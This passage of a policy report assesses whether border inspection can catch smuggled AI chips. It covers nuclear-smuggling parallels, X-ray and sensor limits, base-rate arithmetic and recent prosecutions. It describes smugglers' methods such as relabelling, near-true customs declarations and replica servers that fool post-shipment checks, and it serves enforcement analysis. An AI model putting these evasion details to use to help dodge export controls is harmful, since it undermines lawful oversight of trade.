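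The factsheet also describes a rise in reports of stray radioactive material between 2003 and 2005, when more portal monitors came into use at borders and scrap yards. It records no similar rise in trafficking cases. This suggests that the monitors have been good at finding lost or discarded material. Smugglers of HEU or plutonium have more often been caught through people they talked to than by monitors.

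That pattern has continued since monitors became common. HSToday, citing the Associated Press, counted four stings in Moldova between 2010 and 2015 in which smugglers offered uranium or caesium to undercover agents. An expert interviewed by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, also said that recent cases are often stings. He knew of none in which the material came close to the minimum needed for a nuclear explosive, and most involved natural, depleted or slightly enriched uranium.

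Monitors may be more useful than these cases suggest. GAO's 20 cases ended in 2001, before the United States and its partners had installed most of their equipment, so monitors had few chances to detect smuggling. Monitors may also deter people from trying official crossings, an effect that a database of seizures can't measure. Stings mainly catch thieves who steal first and look for a buyer afterwards, since a smuggler who already has a buyer has no need to approach a stranger. Critics of the German operations of the 1990s also argued that police buyers had created some of the demand.

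Reporting is voluntary as well. In 2025, only 34 of the database's 145 member states reported anything. Officials told GAO that some governments keep cases quiet to protect an investigation or avoid embarrassment, and nobody knows how many sales succeed. The record is therefore too incomplete to calculate a detection rate for portal monitors, but it provides very little evidence that governments usually catch nuclear smugglers by detecting radiation at the border.

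### Centrifuge parts aboard the BBC China

A country that wants a bomb may prefer to buy the equipment to make HEU. Most enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant links thousands of them. New centrifuges are made of metal or carbon fibre and contain no uranium, so a portal monitor can't detect their parts.

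In the 1990s Libya began buying centrifuge technology from a network built by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme. Libya eventually ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. A company in Malaysia made many of the parts and later said it had not known what they were for. American and British intelligence agencies had been watching the network, and in 2003 they learned that a consignment was travelling to Libya on a German-owned cargo ship, the *BBC China*.

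The shipping documents described the goods as used machine parts. The owner diverted the vessel to the Italian port of Taranto that October at the German government's request, and officials removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge components. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Historians disagree about how much the seizure influenced that decision, because Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March.

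Intelligence led officials to the five containers, but they missed another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship, and no instrument at the port alerted them to it. It reached Libya in March 2004, and the authorities there, who had by then renounced the programme, reported it.

Countries cooperate on searching ships for suspect cargo through the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003 and 107 countries have endorsed. Even when they know which ship carries a suspect container, the container can still be hard to reach. The National Academies explains that containers on a ship typically stand only 18 to 24 inches apart, in stacks that can be ten or more deep. A boarding party has no practical way to open one at sea. The ship has to go to a port with a suitable crane, which requires permission from the country where it is registered, its owner or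 its captain. Governments also have to consider who will pay if they delay a cargo ship and find nothing.

### Teaching customs officers to recognise equipment

Without a tip, customs officers have to inspect the goods and paperwork themselves. The US Energy Department has helped other countries with this since the 1990s. According to GAO, its early export control programme, mainly for Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, helped governments set up licensing systems, explained the rules to companies, and trained border officers to recognise nuclear-related goods that needed a licence. The department spent $22 million on this work between 1992 and 2001.

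The training later became known as Commodity Identification Training. Instructors use photographs and physical samples to show officers what controlled goods look like and how they differ from everyday versions. For example, an ordinary industrial valve may be brass or plain steel, while a valve for uranium gas needs a corrosion-resistant material and an airtight seal. Officers also learn to notice when the price, packaging or stated use of a shipment doesn't fit the goods inside. If they think something might need a licence, they hold the shipment and call a specialist, so they don't have to decide on the spot. The department trains local experts to run the courses because customs officers change posts often.

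Even specialists who examine the goods can disagree about their purpose. In 2001, officials in Jordan intercepted high-strength aluminium tubes on their way to Iraq. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, while centrifuge experts at the Energy Department thought they suited conventional rockets much better. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that the tubes had most likely been for rockets. A radiation spectrum from plutonium would have left no room for such a dispute.

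### Whether a chip resembles a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues compare a chip to a centrifuge in a footnote, and for border control that comparison is better than the one in their sentence about ports. Neither a new centrifuge nor a switched-off chip emits radiation that would reveal it, and both can pass as ordinary industrial goods. Both are also most useful in large numbers, so a smuggler can split an order across many shipments and still deliver most of it if a few are lost.

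If chips are more like centrifuges, their lack of radiation is a less unusual problem. Governments have spent decades trying to control nuclear equipment that no radiation monitor can detect, using licences, suppliers' reports, trained officers and intelligence, all of which are available for chips. But Khan's network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya before governments broke it up, so a system that depends on tips can take many years to stop a determined seller.

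The comparison is weaker in what an officer learns by finding the goods. Centrifuge rotors have hardly any use outside enrichment, and very few buyers can lawfully own them, so an officer who recognises one has good reason to hold it. AI servers are ordinary commercial products, and an officer who recognises one learns little about whether the shipment is legal, because that depends on the customer. In this respect, chips are more like the industrial radioactive sources that GAO's investigators drove across the border with forged papers.

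Centrifuges also become easier to detect once they have run, because inspectors can find uranium particles on them even after cleaning and shipment abroad. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found traces of HEU at enrichment sites in Iran, and later linked much of it to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. Running centrifuges requires a supply of uranium, which governments track separately. Chips process data, which leaves no residue on them and which nobody has to declare.

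On the other hand, chips should be easier to control at the source than centrifuges. A country with the designs and good engineers can make its own centrifuges, as Pakistan did with plans that Khan had taken from the Netherlands. His network could order components from workshops in several countries, and no workshop had to make a complete machine. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a government could know exactly how many exist and who first bought them. Intelligence agencies never knew this about Khan's centrifuges.

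## What border instruments can tell about an AI chip

A border officer has only the crate, its paperwork and whatever instruments the port owns. Nearly all passive instruments, such as radiation monitors, fail to detect a switched-off AI server. Active instruments, which send in X-rays or radio waves, can often detect electronics in a crate, but officers need to know much more than that.

### What a switched-off server gives off

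A running AI server is easy to detect. One with eight chips can draw about ten kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and it needs loud fans to stay cool. Its circuits also emit radio noise. The server stops producing heat, sound and radio noise when its power is cut, and within hours it cools to the temperature of its crate.

Even when a server is switched off, a coin-sized battery on its main circuit board usually keeps the clock running. The clock's quartz crystal vibrates 32,768 times a second, but the signal is far too weak to pick up through the server's metal case and a steel container. Detecting it also wouldn't identify an AI server, because ordinary desktop computers have the same part.

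Chips are very slightly radioactive because their packaging, especially the solder, contains tiny amounts of uranium, thorium and the elements these decay into. In the late 1970s Intel engineers traced unexplained memory errors to alpha particles from this material, and manufacturers have used purer materials ever since. A common limit for the purest grade of these materials is 0.002 alpha particles per square centimetre per hour. At that limit, a surface the size of the main piece of silicon in an H100, about eight square centimetres, would emit one alpha particle about every two and a half days. By comparison, a gram of uranium-235 emits 43,000 gamma rays a second.

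The alpha particles from these impurities travel only a few centimetres in air and a few hundredths of a millimetre in plastic or silicon, so most stop inside the chip's packaging and none leave the box. The impurities also emit a few gamma rays, which could pass through the crate, but these are too few to pick out from the several hundred a second emitted by the potassium in a truck driver's body. Passive detectors of radiation, heat or radio waves therefore have nothing useful to measure, so the second premise is sound.

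### What a cargo X-ray shows

According to *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016), most cargo scanners send X-rays or gamma rays through the container and record how much comes out on the other side. This produces a grey shadow picture in which everything along the beam's path overlaps. An officer searches the picture for threats, odd shapes and anything that doesn't match the shipping documents.

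Containers are much harder to search this way than luggage. A 40-foot container holds about 68 cubic metres, roughly a thousand times as much as a cabin bag. Airports can scan luggage with computed tomography (CT), which combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, but a CT machine big enough for a container is hard to build. Some cargo scanners take images from two or three angles instead.

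The image also gives some information about materials. How much of the beam gets through depends on both the material and its thickness, so a thin sheet of steel can look the same as a thick block of plastic. Scanners can separate the two effects by using two X-ray energies. If *T* is the fraction that gets through, *x* the thickness, and μ a number that describes how strongly the material absorbs X-rays at that energy, then

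*T* = e^(−μ*x*), so ln *T*₁ / ln *T*₂ = μ₁ / μ₂.

The thickness cancels out, leaving a ratio that depends only on the material. For idealised beams of 6 and 3 million electronvolts, the ratio calculated from standard absorption tables is about 0.69 for carbon, 0.75 for aluminium, 0.76 for silicon, 0.84 for iron, 0.86 for copper and 1.04 for lead. Lead's ratio is clearly different from the others, but silicon's is almost identical to aluminium's, and copper's is very close to iron's.

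Real scanners do worse than this because their beams mix many energies and their images are noisy. Rogers and colleagues describe an early system that tried to sort materials into four groups, represented by hydrocarbons, aluminium, iron and lead. Even at the thickness where it worked best, its error rate in telling water from aluminium reached 40%. Grouping neighbouring pixels improved the results, but most later researchers concentrated on finding heavy elements, which can indicate radioactive material or its shielding. Cargo X-rays are therefore best at detecting the materials that matter in nuclear smuggling. An AI server is mostly steel, aluminium, copper and plastic, like many other machines.

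An AI server's shape and weight are more distinctive. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms, according to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Many ordinary data-centre servers weigh less than a quarter of that. Each chip in an AI server also needs a large block of metal fins to carry away heat, so a clear image might show eight of these blocks in a regular pattern. An officer who had studied examples could probably tell such a machine from a basic server if it travelled alone. This would be much harder if the machine were on a pallet stacked several deep, or if smugglers had removed the chips and sent them separately.

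X-rays are much less useful for telling chip models apart. After the controls of October 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by reducing the speed at which the A100 and H100 exchange data with other chips. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy the slower versions but not the faster ones. A cargo X-ray can't measure the speed of a data connection, and the printed model name is too thin a marking to show up. A laboratory CT scanner could reveal some differences between other models, such as the number of memory stacks beside the processor, but the chip would have to be taken out of its crate for the scan, and an inspector could then read the label.

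### Software that recognises goods in X-ray images

Even experienced screeners struggle to judge what kind of goods an X-ray cargo image shows, according to *Joint Shape and Texture Based X-Ray Cargo Image Classification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014). Researchers have therefore tried to automate the work, and their results depend heavily on what the software has to find.

Cars are easy to detect. Rogers and colleagues report that a neural network detected every container with a car in it, including those where other goods hid the car, and raised false alarms on only 0.22% of the rest. Another network detected 90% of small metal objects about the size of a drill, with false alarms on 0.8% of images.

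Checking whether a container holds what its documents list is harder. Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System (HS), an international list of numbered categories. One program matched images to HS categories correctly 48% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016) reports that Zhang and colleagues assigned 51% of images to the right category. But they had left out containers less than half full. Rogers and colleagues object that a smuggler could half-fill a container on purpose.

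Later work made the task easier. Che, Xing and Zhang (2018), in *A Comprehensive Solution for Deep-Learning Based Cargo Inspection to Discriminate Goods*, used data from shipping documents to rule out unlikely answers and had a person check the result. Krebbers, in *On the application of deep learning methods in the real world*, a master's thesis with Dutch customs, limited the choice to 14 common classes, including bananas, tyres and cars, and several standard neural networks then performed very well. But 14 classes are a small part of the problem, since Dutch customs' coding system allows up to 10 billion codes, and a network that can tell these classes apart may still confuse two kinds of computer.

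In the closest test to finding AI servers, Bagnall, Southam and colleagues (2020) trained software to tell electrical items from other objects in luggage. Their paper, *Detecting Electric Devices in 3D Images of Bags*, used CT scans of 45 bags containing 624 items, 81 of them electrical. In each round, they trained the software on 44 bags and then used it to classify the objects in the remaining one.

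| Test | Electrical items found | Other items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3D scans | 94% | 0.4% |
| 3D scans, device type not in the training data | 78% | 0.3% |
| The same scans flattened to 2D | 42% | 2.4% |

These figures overstate how well the software would work in practice, because in all three tests a person had already marked the outline of each object. Even with that help, the software missed more than half of the electrical items when the images were flat, as most cargo images are. Its task was also simpler than that of a customs officer looking for AI chips, who has to tell one electrical device from another.

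Most of this research is several years old, and image recognition has improved greatly since then, so it would be a mistake to treat 48% as a ceiling. *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a model that handles both images and language to X-ray screening, using more than 52,000 captioned images of 28 classes of contraband. Wen, Gao and colleagues claim the best results so far and say that the model also works well on unfamiliar kinds of images. A customs service with thousands of labelled scans of AI servers might well train software to recognise them. None of the experiments described here tried this, so they give no error rate for AI servers.

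### Junction detectors and dogs

Security teams look for hidden microphones with a nonlinear junction detector, which works even when the microphone is off. The detector sends out a radio signal at a single frequency. A semiconductor junction, the boundary between two differently treated regions of a chip, passes current more easily in one direction than the other, so its response includes a term proportional to the square of the incoming signal. Squaring a wave produces another wave at twice the frequency. If the detector transmits at 2.4 gigahertz and receives an echo at 4.8, there is probably a semiconductor nearby. Rusty or loosely touching metal can also produce an echo at twice the original frequency, but its echo at three times that frequency is usually stronger.

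The method has a very short range. The power that reaches the junction falls with the square of the distance. For a weak signal, the strength of the echo depends on the square of that power, and the echo weakens with the square of the distance again on its way back. The returning signal therefore falls with the sixth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves one sixty-fourth of the echo. Operators normally sweep the antenna close to a wall or furniture. They couldn't search a closed shipping container this way, because steel blocks radio waves. A server's metal case blocks most of them too, though some may leak through vents and gaps around cables.

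In air freight, officers could sweep individual cardboard boxes with the detector. This might expose circuit boards declared as clothing, but it wouldn't reveal AI chips in a box declared as computer parts, because the detector can't distinguish an AI chip from the chip in a washing machine.

Dogs can learn to find electronics by smell, although Grunewald and Aird contrast AI chips with drugs, which dogs can smell and officers can usually recognise on sight. In the early 2010s, the Connecticut State Police began training dogs to find phones, memory cards and USB drives by the smell of triphenylphosphine oxide, a chemical common in such devices. The dogs have helped police find storage devices that suspects had hidden in their homes, where a hidden memory card is suspicious. A dog searching for AI chips in a cargo warehouse full of electronics could signal at one pallet after another.

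An earlier experiment shows that detecting an object isn't enough to identify contraband. In 2006 the film industry brought two Labradors, Lucky and Flo, to the FedEx hub at Stansted airport to look for pirated DVDs. The dogs were very good at finding parcels of discs, but when customs officers opened the parcels, every disc was legitimate.

That trial measured how well dogs find discs. No comparable figure exists for how well they find pirated ones, because dogs can't smell whether a disc is pirated. A dog trained to find AI servers would likewise be unable to tell smuggled servers from legal ones. Scent detection has limits even when the goods are always illegal. Grunewald and Aird cite an estimate that about a third of the cocaine smuggled out of South America travels on commercial ships.

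### When the same server is legal or illegal

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is suspect almost anywhere. Research reactors and a few other users receive lawful shipments, but these are rare, and governments plan and guard each one. If an officer finds HEU in a truck and nobody has announced the shipment, that alone is reason enough to hold the truck. Exporting an AI chip, by contrast, may or may not be an offence, depending on the chip's destination, its licence and what the exporter has declared.

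Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends an AI server to a data centre in Malaysia. American export rules apply even though the server never enters the United States, because they also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. If the buyer needs a licence, the shipment is lawful only if the buyer has one and didn't get it by lying about who would use the server. The buyer might also be honest when the server arrives but sell it to a restricted Chinese company six months later. The server would look the same in an X-ray in all of these cases. In the last case, officers would have no reason to stop the shipment even if they knew the buyer's intentions, because nobody would have planned an offence yet.

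X-rays might help inspectors distinguish AI servers from other goods, including other electronics. But a smuggled server can be identical to a licensed one, and inspectors couldn't tell those apart even with better imaging.

Export controls require someone to check what leaves a country, but Grunewald and Aird point out that most customs services pay more attention to imports than to exports. In the example, this checking falls to officers in Taiwan and later in Malaysia, who enforce their own countries' laws and may have no duty to enforce American ones. Cargo that only changes planes or ships often waits in a bonded warehouse, which the authorities treat as outside the country, and it can leave again without clearing local customs.

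The last border on the route is China's. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird assumed that Beijing would support large-scale smuggling and that Chinese customs officers would therefore not stop it. Beijing has since limited imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, so those officers may now have reasons to stop some shipments. But they would be enforcing China's import policy, which Beijing could change even if the American rules stayed the same.

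### Customs codes and physical inspection

An officer usually sees the declaration before the goods. The declaration gives an HS code for each item, with six digits shared between countries and any further digits added by each country. Computers, including both laptops and servers, come under heading 8471, many computer parts under 8473, and processors and other integrated circuits under 8542. The codes exist mainly for tariffs and trade statistics, and they don't show how much computing power a machine has.

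American export rules use a separate list, which puts advanced AI chips under number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. American exporters have to work out whether these numbers apply to their goods. Their classification is closer to what an officer needs to know, but it is still the exporter's own claim. An officer in a third country may have only the HS code, which can be correct even on a smuggled shipment.

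Smugglers can also lie in ways that are hard to disprove. Grunewald and Aird expect them to declare AI chips as consumer graphics cards, which are also Nvidia products, contain similar materials and travel in similar boxes. Declaring servers as furniture is riskier, because an X-ray could expose the lie. Imaging may therefore help indirectly, by forcing smugglers to use descriptions close to the truth.

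Opening a box would show what is inside, but officers open very few. According to Krebbers, the port of Rotterdam had between 150 and 200 customs officers around 2017, and they opened about 7,000 containers a year. He estimates that at least 4.5 million a year called for inspection, so officers opened about one in 640. Dutch customs also scanned up to 50,000 containers a year, or about 1% of the 4.5 million. These figures are for imports, which usually get more attention than exports. Grunewald and Aird repeat a much higher estimate, that 10% of containers worldwide are inspected, but note that its source doesn't specify whether customs or the shipping companies inspect them.

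Container figures may also not apply to smuggled chips. An enforcement expert told Grunewald and Aird that smugglers would probably send chips by air, which is faster and affordable for something so small and valuable. They calculate that a plane with a payload of 68 tonnes could carry about 550 eight-chip servers, or about 4,400 chips. Air cargo comes in smaller pieces than a sea container, so X-ray images of it should be clearer. Airlines and their agents already screen much of it, but for explosives, so a screener has no reason to hold a computer that the documents list as a computer.

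### A base-rate example

Even a very good scanner would struggle to pick out smuggled servers, because they are rare among lawful computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 consignments of computers cross a border in a year, 100 of them are smuggled, and a scanner flags 90% of the smuggled consignments and 5% of the others. It would flag 90 smuggled consignments and about 50,000 lawful ones.

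| | Smuggled | Lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Consignments | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 49,995 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 949,905 |

The scanner raises 50,085 alarms, of which only 90, or about 0.2%, are correct. If opening and repacking each flagged consignment took an hour, checking them all would take nearly 30 officers working full time. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would still leave about 5,000 false alarms, or 98% of all alarms.

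A better scanner might not reduce the number of false alarms. If a scanner detects AI servers and 5% of lawful consignments contain them, its 49,995 "false" alarms would all be correct readings, like the nuisance alarms that ceramics cause at a radiation monitor. An officer who opened the crates would find AI servers but still not know which 90 consignments were smuggled.

In the earlier portal monitor example, only one alarm in about 10,000 came from plutonium, a worse ratio than the chip scanner's one in 557. But an officer with a handheld detector could resolve each portal monitor alarm in minutes.

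No handheld instrument can do the same for a chip. An officer would have to find out whether the exporter has a licence, whether the buyer is a real business, and who will use the machine. Suppose a second check could do this quickly, clearing 99% of the lawful consignments and holding 90% of the smuggled ones. Officers would be left with 81 smuggled consignments and about 500 lawful ones, so about one in seven would be worth seizing, which is a workable rate for a customs service.

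Such a check needs reliable records to compare with the shipment. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identified the lack of such records as a main weakness of American enforcement. BIS had no reliable way of knowing where controlled chips were supposed to be, so an officer abroad who found an H100 might not have been able to find out from Washington whether it was in the right place. The paper favoured measures at the point of sale, where a few companies dominate the market, over attempts to catch shipments on their way into China.

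### The "detective border" plan

The US government now wants to combine X-ray images with the kind of records that could support a second check. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (13 August 2026) set out plans for an AI-based "detective border" to target tariff evasion. American tariffs vary by country, so an exporter in a high-tariff country can save money by sending goods through a low-tariff one and declaring a false origin. The report names more than 40 countries with a high risk of this, and most of its evidence concerns Chinese goods.

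The system would combine several kinds of checks:

- anomaly detection, which looks for unusual routes, prices or documents;
- link analysis, which looks for hidden connections between companies;
- capacity validation, which checks whether a supposed factory could have made the goods it ships;
- mirrored-flow verification, which compares the exports one country records with the imports its trading partner records.

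Computer vision would then compare container markings, packaging and X-ray images with the declared cargo. According to the White House, CBP already uses AI to select shipments and help inspect containers. The report describes some of the new functions as already running, but International Trade Insights (2026) and Curtis (2026), in *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown*, describe the system as still in development.

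The White House gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for it. The report says that in the first 526 days of Trump's second term, CBP identified discrepancies in 323,677 shipments after releasing them, up from 93,744 in the previous 526 days. The duties and other charges it assessed in these cases rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. This suggests that CBP has become more active, but tariffs also rose sharply over the same period, which gave importers more reason to cheat and increased the charges for each violation. Since CBP found these discrepancies after release, the figures are weak evidence of its ability to stop goods at the port.

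Chip smuggling is hard to detect because a smuggled server can look the same as a licensed one. Tariff evasion is hard to detect for a similar reason, since a Chinese electric motor with a false Vietnamese label can look the same as one made in Vietnam. The White House's estimates of illegal transshipment and related trade range from $40 billion to $303 billion a year. It acknowledges that the estimates use different definitions, and that some of the shift away from direct trade with China comes from companies actually moving production. Curtis likewise reports that nobody knows how much of the shift is illegal. An AI system trained on such data would have few confirmed cases of fraud to learn from.

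An alarm from the system would usually start an investigation. The law firm Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* says importers can expect a request for information from CBP, a subpoena or similar demand from the Justice Department, or a notice that customs has detained or seized their goods. The Justice Department made trade fraud a priority on the same day, and its new fraud division expected to have 500 lawyers and other staff by the end of August. These officials would follow up on alarms, as inspectors with handheld detectors do for nuclear material. According to Curtis, such cases often take years to build, and the goods often keep arriving in the meantime.

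As it stands, the plan would do little about AI chips because it covers goods entering the United States, while smuggled chips are either leaving the country or travelling between two others. But some of its methods could work for exports, including two that don't need an image of the crate. Link analysis might show that five small buyers in different countries share an owner. Capacity validation could be used to check customers, since a company that orders 1,000 AI servers but has no building with enough electricity to run them probably intends to send them elsewhere.

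Mirrored trade figures look less promising for chips. They could show that a country records far more servers arriving than its data centres could use, but customs codes put AI servers in the same broad category as ordinary computers. Grunewald and Aird add that a hidden shipment is less likely to stand out in a country that already exports a lot of electronics to China, such as Taiwan, Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore, the Philippines or Thailand.

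## How smuggled AI chips have been caught

In most known cases of AI chip smuggling, the evidence came from false paperwork, company records or people who talked to investigators. If border instruments could tell smuggled chips from lawful goods, some cases should have begun with a scanner, and customs services and prosecutors have now described enough cases to check.

### The Malaysian seizures

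On 5 June 2026, customs officers inspecting cargo in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. They were listed in the paperwork as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that the servers had arrived by air and were bound for another Asian country, which would have required a permit under Malaysian law.

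On 15 October, officers in the same zone found 30 more servers, this time described as "electric components". They were worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The airport's customs director said a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, was probably responsible.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the value of the syndicate's seized goods at more than $25 million. The June and October seizures account for nearly all of that, so the other attempts must have been small or customs has not valued them. Officials have not disclosed the chip model or where the servers were going. The October machines were worth about $407,000 each and the June ones about $180,000, which suggests the later shipment contained newer or more powerful chips.

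In both cases, officers found goods that didn't match the declaration. Customs has not explained why officers picked those consignments. An X-ray image, a tip or an unusual route could have prompted the inspections. By October, customs also had a lead from the June seizure, because it had called in the Malaysian company that handled that shipment.

In 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of US origin. This made the officers' job easier, because chips in transit without a permit are illegal whoever the final buyer is. An AI server in the free trade zone is now a little more like uranium, since officers who recognise it have little left to check except the permit. A smuggler could still pass this check by lying about the customer to get a permit.

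Both false descriptions were close to the truth, so an officer would probably have had to open the box to notice the difference. Five days after the June seizure, officials at the same airport found 4,760 vape cartridges hidden in computer casings. The liquid contained methamphetamine, so officials didn't need to check for a permit to know the shipment was illegal.

### Chinese and Hong Kong customs

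China tightened its own customs checks on chips in autumn 2025. Capacity's *China tightens custom checks on Nvidia AI chips amid growing tech tensions* (2025), citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reported that Beijing had sent specialised customs teams to major ports to examine semiconductor imports. The teams paid particular attention to the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American limits, so they were looking partly for chips that the United States was willing to let China have. Chinese authorities were also reportedly investigating smuggling and false declarations, but the report gives no seizure figures.

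Earlier seizures around Hong Kong and Macau mostly involved processors for ordinary computers, which people smuggled to avoid import taxes. In 2022, a woman crossing from Macau to the mainland city of Zhuhai hid 202 processors under a false pregnancy bump. Officers became suspicious because the bump looked too big for the stage of pregnancy she claimed. Smugglers on the route from Hong Kong have also packed graphics cards with live lobsters.

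In cases like these, concealment gives officers a reason to act, because honest importers don't hide processors on their bodies. An AI server weighs more than 100 kilograms, which is too heavy to smuggle that way. But smugglers have little need to hide a server when they can send it as ordinary freight with a plausible label.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million of the money came from China.

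Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. Both have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, and The Wire China reports that officials announced the case the same day the government said it would allow H200 sales to China.

*Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), written by a BIS special agent in the case against Gong, describes how agents found one group of shipments. On 10 May 2025, a representative of an American logistics company told investigators about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and another 26 on their way. The representative had seen Nvidia markings on earlier shipments and gave agents photographs of them. Agents were already investigating the network, but the complaint doesn't reveal what first alerted them to it.

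Two days later an undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse. He watched two men cover Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. One of the men told him in Mandarin that they were changing the labels for "export purposes". By the next day the workers had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes and added stickers describing the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

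Gong allegedly hired the men through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". Members posted photographs of the products next to a tape measure so that somebody could print labels the right size to cover the barcode and the Nvidia trademark.

The government already had records of similar shipments, because American exporters have to file an electronic declaration for any goods worth $2,500 or more. From 12 March until at least 13 May, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapter" products going to an air freight facility near Toronto airport. The shipping company stated that the products needed no licence and left the export classification number blank. The supposed American seller's address in Colorado was a shared office where nobody had heard of the seller.

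An automated search might have flagged those filings, since the blank field and the untraceable seller are both warning signs. But the field can also be blank for many cheap, harmless parts. Agents looked up the filings in May, when they already knew which company to search for.

After BIS removed the pallets, the people waiting for them thought the undercover agent had stolen them. According to the complaint against Yuan (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*), one of the alleged conspirators offered the agent $1 million to return the goods, on condition that inspectors could check them first. Yuan allegedly arranged for six people to inspect them. They opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory, and the $1 million then arrived in a bank account the government had set up. Three trucks came for the cargo the next morning, but BIS agents detained it again, this time openly.

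The goods were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 H200 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold eight chips. BIS also listed 23 Nvidia baseboards whose part and model it could not identify because somebody had altered the labels.

One of Yuan's employees also became a cooperating witness and told agents about another batch of chips that the company had stored and later sent abroad. An alleged conspirator had asked him to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones, but Yuan, who thought the false labels would look suspicious, told him not to. The employee removed the original labels and left the chips unlabelled.

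### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In the largest American case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to send servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that one of the other men was still a fugitive.

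Prosecutors allege that the servers went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then moved them into "unmarked boxes" for the journey to China, according to the indictment as quoted by CFO Dive. About half a billion dollars' worth allegedly went in three weeks in the spring of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). At roughly $300,000 per server, that would be some 1,700 machines, or about three planeloads by Grunewald and Aird's estimate of a cargo plane's capacity.

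The Southeast Asian company was supposed to be keeping the servers in its warehouses. The group allegedly filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to convince Super Micro's compliance staff that the servers were there. American officials can also visit a foreign buyer to check whether exported goods are where they should be, which BIS calls a post-shipment verification. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the preparations for one in December 2025. One of the defendants and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, stuck them on the replicas, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes.

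Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, which gave prosecutors strong evidence, but it is unclear how they first learned of the scheme. If the allegations are true, the inspection had a basic weakness, because a serial number on a sticker does not prove which device the sticker is attached to.

### Greg Lui and the Malaysian route

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian computer company Earthmade. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he sent servers worth more than $300 million to China. He is charged with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money, and has not yet responded publicly to the charges.

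Prosecutors say that Lui bought the servers from American manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 and gave them false documents naming buyers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the exports needed no licence. Freight companies then sent the servers on to China. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024.

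The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the evidence for one order of 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. A packing list recorded their shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

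An inspector in Los Angeles could have opened every box in that consignment and found exactly the servers on the packing list. The alleged lie was about where they would go after Malaysia. Bank records and emails could show where the servers were going, but investigators usually get those long after the goods have left. In this case, the indictment came about two years after the shipments.

### Cases that turned on an address or a purchase order

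Export officials sometimes discover that a customer is fake by visiting its address. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a California company, ALX Solutions. One of its invoices, for more than $28.4 million, named a customer in Singapore. US export control officers found no such company at the listed address, according to Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China*. By then the chips appeared to have gone to other buyers.

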